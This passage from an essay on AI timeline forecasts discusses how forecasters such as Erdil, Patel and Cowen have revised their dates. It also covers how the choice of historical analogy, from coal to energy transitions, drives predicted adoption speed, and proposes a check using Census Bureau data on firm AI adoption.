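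Erdil's forecasts have also become much earlier. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median for American growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, while his colleague Matthew Barnett's was 2035 to 2040. In another interview with Patel, he thought full automation of remote work was about thirty years away. Full automation would almost certainly bring growth above 5%, so his median is now at least fifteen years earlier. His predictions for 2027 are still fairly concrete and limited: AI that can beat any computer game sold on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

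Patel has come round to a short forecast despite his doubts about current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and objected that it looked nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He doesn't think today's models could automate all office work even if every firm adopted them. His 2030 date rests on AI improving AI, so the reader's experience with current tools is weak evidence about it.

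The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects organisations to be rebuilt around agents, and mentions a job advertisement for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with agents' help. He says there is no good answer to how long the rebuilding will take, but rejects the view of some people he knows at Anthropic that it will take a year or two. A new think tank can start that way at once, but an existing university would have to be rebuilt, so a forecast that gives one date for both is bound to be wrong about one of them.

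### Choosing the analogy

A forecaster can support almost any date by choosing which past transition to compare AI with. If T is 2029 and AI spreads as fast as gas stoves did in Indonesia, it would be doing half its potential work by about 2032. If it spreads at the pace of world energy transitions, which have a Δt of 80 to 130 years, it would reach that point between 2113 and 2165.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that much of the disagreement about AI is really about how technology changes over time, and over what period to measure it. Their best example is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought, and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Smil has used coal's history to argue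 that big changes take generations.

Adams and Smil both had the coal figures right, but Adams tracked tonnage and Smil tracked coal's share of all fuel. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, accepts that each technology levels off along an S-curve, but argues that each new curve is steeper than the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Bento and Wilson found that recent energy technologies have not had shorter formative phases, which counts against his argument, at least for energy.

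Economic modellers face the same temptation. Potlogea and Ho left the three brakes out of *GATE*'s default settings because they worried that adding one bottleneck after another would amount to forcing the model towards a result they had already decided was reasonable. But leaving out adoption delays is also a choice, and it produced a growth rate for 2027 that they didn't believe.

Fisher and Severini's criticism applies to both slow and fast forecasts, although they think people who expect a transformation have more to prove. Some analogies can still be better than others, because forecasters can ask which causes of past delay apply to AI before looking at any dates. They can also say in advance which kind of work a comparison covers and what evidence would count against it.

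That check is already possible for adoption by firms. About 23% of American firms used AI in the late summer of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's broader question. If every firm eventually adopts, the share two years later should be about 63% for a Δt of 5 years, 42% for 10, 30% for 25 and 26% for 50. The two slowest cases will be hard to tell apart by then, but either would be clearly different from the fastest. The comparison also requires the Bureau to keep its question unchanged until 2028.
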